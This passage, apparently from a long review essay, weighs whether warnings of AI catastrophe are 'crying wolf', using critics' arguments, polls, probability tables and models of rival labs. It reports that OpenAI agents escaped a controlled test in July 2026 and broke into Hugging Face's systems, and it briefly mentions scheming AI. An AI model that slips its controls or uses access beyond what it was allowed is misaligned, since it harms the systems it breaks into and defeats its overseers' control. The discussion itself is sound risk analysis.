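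The choice of which stories to tell adds another bias. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* belongs to a collection about nuclear risks called "Heroes and Hiccups". Petrov is a hero because he was right to doubt the alarm. If the missiles had been real, people would remember the same decision, made for the same reasons, as a terrible failure. Duty officers who treated a false alarm as real until someone corrected them are less likely to become famous, and their cases may still be secret. Before June 1980, NORAD did not keep records of false messages caused by its own equipment, although its staff thought there were two or three a year.

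## Warnings about AI and the charge of crying wolf

A warning that AI could wipe out humanity concerns an event that has never happened, like the missile attack on North America that NORAD's officers watch for. Those officers could check an alarm against another sensor within minutes. Warnings about AI are mostly predictions of what future systems will do, and nobody can check those predictions until developers build the systems. Meanwhile, each new system that does little harm gives critics a reason to dismiss the next warning.

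These warnings drew wide attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* points out that such claims were not new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of the danger in a 2014 book.

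### The charge

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) accuses technology leaders of warning for years about lost jobs, loss of control and unimaginable risks. "None of that has come to pass," he writes. He also lists failed promises. Bill Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk expected someone to have walked on Mars by now. These examples suggest that technology leaders are poor forecasters, but the predictions weren't warnings, so they can't count as false alarms.

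Jones considers AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure serious risks, and he complains that constant exaggeration makes people doubt warnings about them.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) writes that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) begins by describing a panic in which leading researchers and executives demanded a halt to more powerful AI, then reveals that it took place in March 2023. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said in a panel discussion in late 2024 that people were starting to discount the predictions of AI safety advocates because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world.

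### Whether the warnings are advertising

Other critics think the warnings are useful to the companies whether or not the danger is real. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He adds that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing.

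Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the argument more cautiously. He says that customers who hear that AI could end civilization may conclude that it can handle their email, and investors may conclude that the companies are worth a trillion dollars. He accepts that the risks may be real and that the people giving the warnings may not be trying to sell anything.

Critics disagree about what the companies want from governments. Jones suspects they favor regulation because it would raise costs for smaller rivals. Sparkes, in *هل يخرج الذكاء الاصطناعي حقاً عن السيطرة؟* ("Is AI really getting out of control?"), quotes Mhairi Aitken, formerly of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks companies call for a slowdown to look responsible and so avoid regulation. A company could want some laws and fear others. But if warnings count as self-interested whether a company seeks regulation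 or avoids it, almost nothing the company does could disprove the charge.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that many people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. By his account, over half of 1,580 AI researchers in one survey, most of them academics, saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and began warning the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize it. By contrast, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

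Alexander also shows that the leaders were warning about AI before their companies existed. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger from superintelligent AI in 2013, before he worked in technology. Sam Altman said it was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he helped start OpenAI.

This is strong evidence that the leaders did not invent the danger to sell a product they already had. It is weaker evidence about their present motives. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are also the most likely to start AI companies, and they can sincerely believe a warning while knowing that it impresses investors.

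Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, also rejects the advertising theory, arguing that the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing because they have encouraged politicians to call for pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly. It adds that people who speak out against AI companies can gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, though in its view this doesn't invalidate what they say.

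The warnings do seem to have put off some customers. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop. These changes are self-reported, and most of these people had cut back rather than stopped. The poll also doesn't measure investors' views, and Seymour and Serazio are at least as concerned with investment as with customers.

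A person's motives for giving a warning matter much less when outsiders can check the evidence than when the only evidence is that person's word. Outsiders can, for example, examine the records of a break-in by AI agents.

### Which warnings could be false alarms

Critics group together different kinds of warnings. Some were forecasts with a time frame, such as Hinton's 2023 prediction that AI would become smarter than people within five to 20 years. Nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043, and it was about AI's abilities rather than a disaster.

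Hubinger's forecast also has a date, but it gives people a nearly 90% chance of surviving. If someone starts out thinking the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, ten safe years should lower the probability they give to the 10% estimate only from 50% to 47%. A single forecast of this kind can therefore never become a clear false alarm. Researchers can check whether a forecaster's 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time, but only if the forecaster makes many of them about events that people survive.

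In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, holding back the full version for several months because it feared that people would use it for misinformation and similar abuse. The delay was a precaution under uncertainty, but critics often recall it as a claim that the model was too dangerous to release, as if OpenAI had predicted a catastrophe. Companies have since let anyone download far more capable models, so the delay almost certainly prevented no disaster. By the cost-loss rule, however, a short delay with little downside could still have been the right decision.

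In March 2023, an open letter called for an immediate pause in developing more powerful AI systems, and in May a one-sentence statement asked the world to take the risk of extinction seriously. Neither predicted when a disaster would happen. Companies built more powerful systems anyway and no catastrophe followed, which suggests that the pause was not needed to prevent one in the three years that followed. This doesn't strictly make the letter a false alarm, but many readers probably remember it as one, because they can reasonably infer from a demand for an immediate halt that the danger is close.

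Developers also declare risk levels for their own models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological and chemical capability in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as having "high" cybersecurity capability in February 2026. Both times it said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. If better tests later show that a model lacked the capability, the declaration was a false alarm, and over many releases testers could calculate a false alarm ratio. A high ratio would not necessarily be a fault, since OpenAI deliberately set a low threshold for these declarations.

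### A search for failed predictions

If AI safety advocates had often predicted disasters that didn't happen, critics should be able to name some of the predictions. Around the start of 2025, a supporter of the movement looked for some and published the results on an internet forum. The supporter read several prominent accusations of crying wolf, none of which cited a specific failed prediction. The supporter then asked on Twitter for any dated or otherwise specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong, and received none that qualified.

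The writer admitted that the search was not thorough. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the writer's followers were on the same side of the debate, and only a full review of everything advocates had said could prove that no such predictions existed. The writer also set a high bar and was judging their own movement. The result is still a little embarrassing for the critics, who had every reason to produce an example.

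The writer conceded that some cases could have a similar effect on the public. The Future Society, a nonprofit, had proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10^23 computing operations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if their goals were badly wrong. Models of that size were already in public use, including one that Meta had let anyone download. The writer thought the threshold was a mistake, but considered it a proposed rule rather than a failed prediction. StopAI, a protest group, had reportedly claimed that all models above the same size risked causing extinction, and later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't confirm this, but thought that, if true, it would be the clearest example of crying wolf. The writer also agreed that a popular social media account about AI danger tended to sensationalize research.

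These concessions matter more than the strict result because people's beliefs about false alarms can differ from the actual record, as they did with flood and tornado warnings. Few people will distinguish between proposing to regulate a model and predicting that the model will kill them.

### Warnings that events have partly borne out

In October 2026, three months after AI agents had escaped a test, Jones published his claim that nothing had come to pass. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, without either company knowing at first. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Big Technology reports that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack while pursuing a testing goal.

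Researchers had long warned that AI systems might pursue a goal by means their developers had not approved, and might get around the controls on them. The July attack bears out these two warnings. Aitken attributes such break-ins to human failures rather than to the models. She says the companies were testing whether their models could hack computers and failed to put proper safeguards in place.

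The two readings are compatible. Many of the warnings were about companies building dangerous systems before they could control them, and a company that tests hacking agents without adequate safeguards fits that description. Her reading is a fair objection to describing the agents as rebelling against humanity.

The break-ins make one early step in an extinction scenario more believable, but they do not confirm forecasts of extinction. An agent that breaks into a website is still far from being able to kill billions of people and resist every attempt to stop it, and those later steps remain as speculative as before. Big Technology, which takes the fears seriously, says that estimates such as 10% are guesses.

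### What harmless releases can show

If no harm follows a warning, there may never have been any danger, someone may have averted it, or it may still be coming. Programmers feared, for example, that many computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. They spent years repairing the software, and little went wrong. People afterwards mocked the panic, even though the quiet New Year was partly the result of the warnings.

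When an AI warning hasn't come true, the danger may not have existed, precautions may have averted the harm, or the danger may still be to come. Each explanation calls for different evidence. Testers can check for a dangerous ability directly by removing a model's safeguards and giving it the task in a secure setting. Researchers can compare similar models that companies released with and without precautions to find out whether the precautions averted harm. A future danger is the hardest to rule out, because researchers can't tell from weaker models what stronger ones will do.

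Alexander addresses this last possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* by imagining a patient who wants to try an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander sees the same mistake in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest AI models. Opponents argued that the bill's advocates were oversensitive because they had worried about smaller models that turned out to be safe.

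He thinks failed warnings should reduce trust by an amount that depends on how confidently they were made. The table applies his reasoning to AI, assuming someone starts out undecided between a forecaster who gives every new release a certain chance of causing disaster and a skeptic who puts the chance at zero. The last three columns show the probability that the forecaster is right after a number of harmless releases.

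| Forecaster's chance of disaster per release | After 3 releases | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 45% | 35% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

If several releases pass without disaster, people should therefore quickly stop believing a forecaster who gave each one an even chance of disaster, but not one who gave each a small chance. If the risk grows with a model's abilities, safe early releases are even weaker evidence against the warnings, because both the forecaster and the skeptic expected them to be safe.

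Critics can reply that this makes the warnings unfalsifiable. Someone can say "maybe this time" before every release indefinitely, and thirty harmless releases will hardly count against the forecaster. Alexander partly agrees, and describes an imaginary Penny Panic, who says before every American election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely at each election, so people should hold her failed predictions against her. Warnings about a drug's dose are different because every drug becomes toxic at some dose.

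The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI is more like the drug or more like Penny's elections. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That is hard to dispute, and the hacking has already begun. But it doesn't follow that AI will one day be able to exterminate humanity, or that it would do so. The drug story assumes that a lethal dose exists, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that AI could become that dangerous.

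Forecasters can make their claims easier to test by giving dates and probabilities, and by naming events that should happen first if they are right. The supporter who searched for failed predictions accepted a deadline, saying it would be fair to conclude that the movement had cried wolf if no AI capable of taking power from humanity appeared within ten years.

### Whether the public has stopped listening

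If failed warnings had worn out the public, concern about extinction should have fallen as one harmless release followed another. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023), YouGov (2024) and YouGov (2025) later repeated the question:

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
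|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 2024 | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

Concern fell by nine points in two years, which is consistent with a cry-wolf effect. But the first poll came soon after the March 2023 letter, when the subject was in the news, so concern may have fallen because attention faded. The rise to 43% within three months in 2025 fits this second explanation better, since the 2023 warnings had not been borne out any further in the meantime.

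In 2026, concern about AI ending humanity split by politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same warnings and releases, so a history of false alarms can't explain the difference. Party politics may be part of the explanation. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that President Trump, a Republican, has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

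*Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* notes that YouGov's question is ambiguous. Some people may answer according to how likely they think extinction is, and others according to how terrible it would be. The ambiguity makes the level of concern hard to interpret but affects the trend less, because the wording stayed the same.

Comparing polls with different wording is much riskier. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, the poll reported by The Pulse of NH found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. These results don't show that fear of extinction halved in a few weeks, because the first poll measured concern and the second measured how many people saw a high risk.

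Other repeated poll questions cover AI in general, and most show growing unease. Anadolu's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a Pew survey from June in which 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Among those under 30, the share rose from 31% to 55%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August, though with 1,277 respondents the difference could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do them more harm than good had changed little since March, despite the warnings in September. By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

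People could become more worried about AI without believing any warning of extinction. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and many communities object to the data centers that AI needs. These polls make it unlikely that the public has grown indifferent to AI, but they don't measure how much people will believe a researcher's next warning.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has declined. Unlike the villagers in the fable, many Americans apparently distrust the companies but still worry about AI, perhaps because they don't expect them to keep a dangerous technology under control.

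None of these polls asked whether people believe AI warnings less than they used to. An experiment could measure this more directly by randomly assigning some people to read about earlier AI warnings that were not followed by disaster, then showing everyone the same new warning and comparing their responses. Half of the people who read about the earlier warnings could also see the probability each forecaster had given, to test whether stating the odds protects trust in AI warnings as it did in the salting game.

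## Whether AI researchers should hold back warnings to protect their credibility

AI researchers who fear a catastrophe have to decide how strongly to warn of it without knowing how much a false alarm would damage their credibility. A warning now might lead governments and companies to prepare, but it might also use up trust that researchers will need later, when the danger is closer and the evidence is better.

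### The case for restraint

In 2023, while prominent scientists and executives were signing public statements about the risk of extinction from AI, a supporter of their cause argued on an internet forum that the campaign may have been "too successful too soon". The writer thought AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30, but the public was hearing an urgent message and political leaders were staking their reputations on it.

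The writer then imagined a 2028 in which no catastrophe has happened and AI has brought large benefits, along with the less extreme harms that AI ethics researchers had stressed all along. The alarm of 2023 looks silly. But the most dangerous period is only beginning, so researchers now need political leaders to act together, and those leaders remember looking foolish last time.

Experiments offer some evidence that lost trust returns slowly. In the online study of seasonal forecasts, false alarms in the first three seasons still lowered what people would pay for protection in the tenth.

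The evidence should also improve once researchers can test systems they can now only speculate about. If the danger depends on systems that nobody has built yet, waiting a year for better evidence may add little risk. Roulston and Smith's model of weather warnings similarly implies that when false alarms reduce compliance, the best threshold for warning is higher than the cost-loss rule suggests.

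The forum writer still advised saying openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, that it could well take more than a decade, and that the work had to start anyway because it would take a long time. The writer also advised against antagonizing the AI ethics researchers, who would probably look right in five years. Showing restraint about urgency and confidence is much easier to defend than keeping quiet about a danger.

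One reader replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse those who gave warnings in 2023 of crying wolf. The writer called this a strong counterargument. Another reader disagreed, arguing that impressive systems that benefit people and do little visible harm would make the public less willing to believe in the risk. The American polls described in the previous section fit the first reply better so far, since unease about AI has grown.

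### The case for speaking

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that people should expect many false alarms for every real wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. She thinks people have come to treat even one warning that doesn't come true as shameful.

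Grace also criticizes how she reacted when people asked whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf over an early GPT model. She probably assured them that she recalled no such warnings. She now thinks that people who answer this way accept that one mistaken warning would have been a disgrace. The same objection applies to defending the movement by showing that none of its predictions have failed.

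A reader of her essay pointed out that the shepherd and the neighbors may have different stakes. Suppose a wolf attack is 100 times as bad for the shepherd as raising an alarm, but only ten times as bad for the neighbors as answering one. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, the shepherd is right to shout and the neighbors are right to stay home. A researcher who cares a great deal about future generations and a politician who faces an election in two years could differ in the same way even if they accept the same probability, and more accurate warnings wouldn't settle the disagreement.

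Another reader accepted that overreaction to false alarms gives people a valid reason to protect their credibility, but thought Grace was right to urge the public to stop overreacting. That may be good advice for the long run, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to do while the public still overreacts.

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if other people will accept that evidence when it comes. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said they would not. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.

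Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% responded when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly because they don't want to look foolish. He argued that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

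He predicted that no such signal would come for AGI, because people could always argue about what each advance meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned, in part, that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Even leading inventors have misjudged how close they were to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

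Events since 2017 mostly fit Yudkowsky's prediction. He expected skeptics to keep pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots have largely removed that objection, but experts still disagree about the danger, and about whether the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed a loss of control or a badly run test. However, Yudkowsky ruled out only a sign that everybody would accept, and evidence can fall short of that and still persuade many people.

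Grace (2021) made a similar objection. She doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described, because in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. She thought that concern usually grows as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people speak early and accept the embarrassment, and that fear of looking scared slows this process but does not stop it.

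A reader of the essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that people rarely coordinate well before a disaster, citing COVID-19, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Chernobyl reactor accident. These cases are good reason to doubt that gradual concern will be enough, but they don't suggest that researchers would do better to stay quiet.

Early warnings may also affect what people learn from a smaller disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about AI causing extinction, argues that a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI would lead to a wise response only if people were already worried about stronger systems. On this view, a warning that few people act on today can still be useful after an accident.

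Holding back warnings also makes silence less informative. If researchers announce every danger they consider serious, a quiet year is some evidence of safety. If they withhold some warnings to protect their credibility, officials may rely on silence that is little evidence of safety. Once officials discover the policy, they will have reason to doubt the silences and may also wonder about the strategy behind each warning.

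### A break-even calculation

Suppose responding to a warning costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 units if the danger is real. The danger has a 5% chance of being real, and half of the people who hear the warning act on it. Those who act gain an average of 5 − 1 = 4 units each, so the average gain across everyone warned is 2 units.

The possible harm comes later. The alarm has a 95% chance of proving false. Suppose a real danger then follows with a probability of 20%, and researchers warn of it. Anyone who would have acted but now doesn't loses 99 units. If the false alarm lowers compliance by a fraction d, the expected later loss is

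0.95 × 0.20 × 99 × d = 18.81d

This equals the gain of 2 when d is about 0.106. Warning now is therefore worthwhile unless a false alarm would cut later compliance by more than about 10.6 percentage points, from 50% to below 39.4%. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Fall in compliance at which warning now stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points |
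| The first danger has a 2% chance | 2.6 points |
| The first danger has a 10% chance | 25.3 points |
| A real danger follows with a probability of 50% | 4.3 points |
| Responding costs 4 each time | 2.7 points |
| The later danger is ten times as harmful | 1.1 points |
| Researchers recognize the later danger only half of the time | 21.3 points |

In the original example, a false alarm has to put off about a fifth of the people who would otherwise have acted before restraint becomes the better choice, whatever share of people comply at first. If only a quarter comply, the gain from warning now is half as large, but so is the break-even fall in compliance.

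Some measured cry-wolf effects are smaller than that. Among people who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, the share who evacuated again for Fran was only two percentage points lower in areas Bertha had missed than in areas it had hit, although the true gap could have been as large as nine points. In the online forecasting experiment, a history of many false alarms cut offers for protection by about 8%. If warnings about AI work similarly, AI researchers should usually speak up in situations like the original example.

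But supporters of restraint can reply that the later AI danger would be far worse than anything today's systems can do. If it is ten times as harmful, even a two-point loss of compliance is too much. Their case depends on the later danger being much larger and on researchers recognizing it in time. If researchers would miss it half of the time, the break-even loss rises from 1.1 to 2.1 points. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the danger would probably be hard to recognize.

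The example also treats researchers as one person with one reputation, but the public may blame the whole field for one researcher's false alarm. A careful researcher who stays silent does little to protect the field's credibility if others keep exaggerating, and the public loses the more careful account. The shared reputation also gives researchers a reason to warn too often, because someone who exaggerates gets all of the attention and bears only part of the loss of trust.

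### Fear of blame

The calculation assumes that researchers care only about protecting people from harm, but they also have careers to protect. *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies of this reputational risk, with 5,342 participants.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, it would kill millions. Even if it killed only one million people, and preventing each death was valued at $10 million, the expected loss would be $500 billion, 50 times the cost of the vaccine.

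On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their likelihood of warning at an average of 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. They also expected to worry more about blame when they warned publicly (4.12 against 2.90). The researchers had assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so anonymous participants had no reason to expect less attention. The average for public warnings was still above the midpoint of the scale, so fear of blame reduced people's willingness to warn but didn't remove it.

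This fear was stronger when the disaster was less likely. Another 539 Americans imagined a damaging storm that was either very unlikely (1%) but would kill 100 million people, or almost certain (99%) but would kill one million, so expected deaths were nearly the same. Those who imagined the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity (3.67 against 3.24) and feared more blame (4.39 against 3.65). The 381 participants in a Chinese version were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or unlikely.

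In one study, 498 elected local officials in the United States leaned more toward anonymity when warning of a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when warning of a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The average ratings were 3.87 and 4.14, respectively, on a five-point scale where a lower number apparently meant a stronger preference for anonymity.

Caviola and colleagues then asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about two risks from advanced AI. One was unlikely but severe, the other was likely but less severe, and both were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely risk than the likely one (3.56 against 2.96). This result doesn't show how many of them would keep quiet.

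Their worry seems justified. The participants in another of the studies were judges and lawyers, who decide professionally whether others have behaved reasonably. They considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the danger did not occur, even though the warner couldn't have known the outcome.

Most of the studies measured hypothetical choices, so participants didn't risk losing a grant or a job, or being publicly attacked, for warning. The studies are therefore better evidence that people fear blame, and fear it more when the danger is unlikely, than of how often this fear keeps real experts from warning. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, adds that scientists who warn of novel dangers may meet disapproval for holding unconventional views as well as for being doomsayers. Data on such dangers are scarce, so scientists have to speculate, which makes them easier to criticize.

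A researcher can easily mistake worry about their own reputation for concern about the field's. One test is whether they would give the same warning anonymously. A false alarm from an unnamed AI expert would still reduce trust in the field somewhat, so a researcher who would give the warning anonymously but not under their own name is probably protecting themselves.

### Warnings between rival laboratories

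Companies that build AI also have to decide whether to believe each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes two competing laboratories. Each laboratory has a private system that gives it evidence of danger, and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

A warning from a competing laboratory is suspicious because it could be a trick to slow others down and gain ground. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and its rival's system detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the laboratory trusts the rival to report honestly, a warning should raise its estimate to 67%. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival would announce a warning whatever its system showed, the same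 warning should raise the estimate only to 24%.

This distrust doesn't require any earlier false alarms, so it isn't a cry-wolf effect. A laboratory with a perfect record could still have a motive to exaggerate, and holding back its weaker warnings wouldn't remove that motive.

The first result of the conference model is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means a system tends to stay in its present state even after conditions have changed. Each laboratory fears losing its position if it slows down, so it requires too high a level of risk before it will act. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint safety work.

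The second result is that a laboratory can weaken its warning by sharing only its most alarming evidence in the hope of a stronger response. Suppose it runs ten independent tests, each as accurate as the system above, and shares only the most alarming result. A safe model has a 40% chance of failing at least one test. A rival that sees a failed test and knows how it was chosen should therefore raise its estimate that the model is unsafe from 10% to only about 22%. If the laboratory had run just one test and the model had failed it, the estimate should rise to 67%. The laboratory would be more convincing if it committed to publishing all ten results before running the tests.

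Verification helps because it gives the rival evidence that the other laboratory can't select. If the rival runs an independent test after the suspicious warning and finds the same danger, its estimate rises from 24% to 85%. In the conference model, a warning is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This is a serious limitation, since a laboratory far behind may have no comparable model to test. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of an AI race, assumes that companies can observe a rival's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. Under that assumption, warnings about unreleased models would be the hardest to check.

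Sharing information can also make a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes how competitors who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. When researchers warn that a model can do something dangerous, they also reveal their laboratory's progress to rivals.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a related model in which companies can stop racing before a disaster. If they have little trust in each other, they always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be stable outcomes. More transparency doesn't always help at that level of trust, because a company that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first, and the rival can do the same. Stopping early becomes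 stable again only when companies can detect a rival's stop fast enough.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not change what companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a "warning shot", a limited disaster that raises everyone's estimate of the danger. If the winner takes nearly everything, companies are still under pressure to deploy first. The disaster would speed up the race if companies rated their own chances above their rivals'. It would slow the race only if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making companies liable for damage.

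These are all theoretical models of simplified companies, and their conclusions depend on the payoffs their designers chose. They give reasons to expect distrust between laboratories but don't estimate how strong it is.

### Ways to make warnings more credible

Stating a probability is the best-tested alternative to holding back a warning. It improved decisions in the salting game, in which students decided whether to treat icy roads. Caviola and colleagues also found that when a danger failed to appear, people blamed the warner less and trusted them more if the warner had said how likely it was. But the dangers in the salting game were fairly common, and the Caviola study measured reactions to a warning that had already proved false, so neither shows that people will act on a 5% chance of catastrophe.

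People may ignore the probability in a warning. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers treat each estimate of 5% as a claim that there is a wolf. They stop coming after two false alarms, and when the boy warns them a third time, there is a wolf and it eats them.

A reader of the parable noted that the boy's "5%" could mean two things. He could be giving a daily forecast that a wolf has a 5% chance of coming that evening, or he could be shouting whenever he thinks the chance that a wolf is in the village has reached 5%. Repeating the forecast adds nothing new, and villagers who panic at it have misunderstood it. The shout means that something has changed, but villagers may learn to ignore it as people ignore car alarms. Many AI warnings don't make clear which kind they are. A researcher who has put the risk of extinction at 10% for years could say whether a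 new statement repeats that estimate or reports new evidence.

Graded levels would make such changes clearer. Another reader suggested copying counterterrorism agencies, which monitor threats continuously and agree in advance on what to do at each alert level. People in Ukraine responded more strongly to air raid alerts on days with special nationwide warnings, so a rare, higher level may be able to regain attention. AI alert levels would also need agreed responses, because a higher level that doesn't oblige anyone to act could soon become another routine alarm.

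As a remedy, Grace proposes collecting detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one of 20 possible incidents happens. Someone who gave each a 5% chance scores 0.0475, someone who ruled them all out scores 0.05, and someone who gave each a 50% chance scores 0.25.

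The person who exaggerated gets a clearly worse score, but the careful warner and the skeptic score almost the same. A logarithmic score would separate them, because it is infinitely bad for anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. Forecasters have scored weather predictions since the 19th century, but this doesn't show that the public would trust AI researchers more if it could see their scores. Researchers would also have to forecast events short of extinction, such as break-ins or failed safety tests.

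Caviola and colleagues propose anonymous channels through which experts could publish their estimates and evidence, along with their expertise and perhaps the type of organization they work for. In their experiments, people said they were more willing to warn anonymously. But the virus study didn't test whether anyone would believe the warnings, since participants were told that decision-makers would. An anonymous expert has no visible track record and faces no penalty for exaggerating. Caviola and colleagues also suggest an alternative in which institutions ask named experts at regular intervals to list every risk they see, including unlikely ones. Experts might then fear less blame because they would only be answering a question, but this is still a conjecture.

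Joint statements can make warning easier because no one has to go first. In another of their studies, people were much more likely to warn of an unlikely, large-scale danger if others had already done so. A simulation showed how a few people who are more worried, or care less about their reputations, can start a cascade of warnings. These findings concern people's willingness to sign and don't show that a long list of names persuades the public. Each name isn't necessarily separate evidence, either. If 500 researchers have read the same ten papers, they could all repeat the same mistake, as NORAD's command posts did in 1979 when they all displayed a false attack from one faulty source. If the statement proves false, it can damage the reputations of everyone who signed it.

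Objective evidence reduces the need to trust the warner. Caviola and colleagues found that people were more willing to warn when such evidence existed. AI laboratories could provide it by letting outsiders repeat their tests or inspect their records. The conference paper on early warning offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. That safety case deals with scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers. The paper also assesses whether laboratories could gain by manipulating current warning systems.

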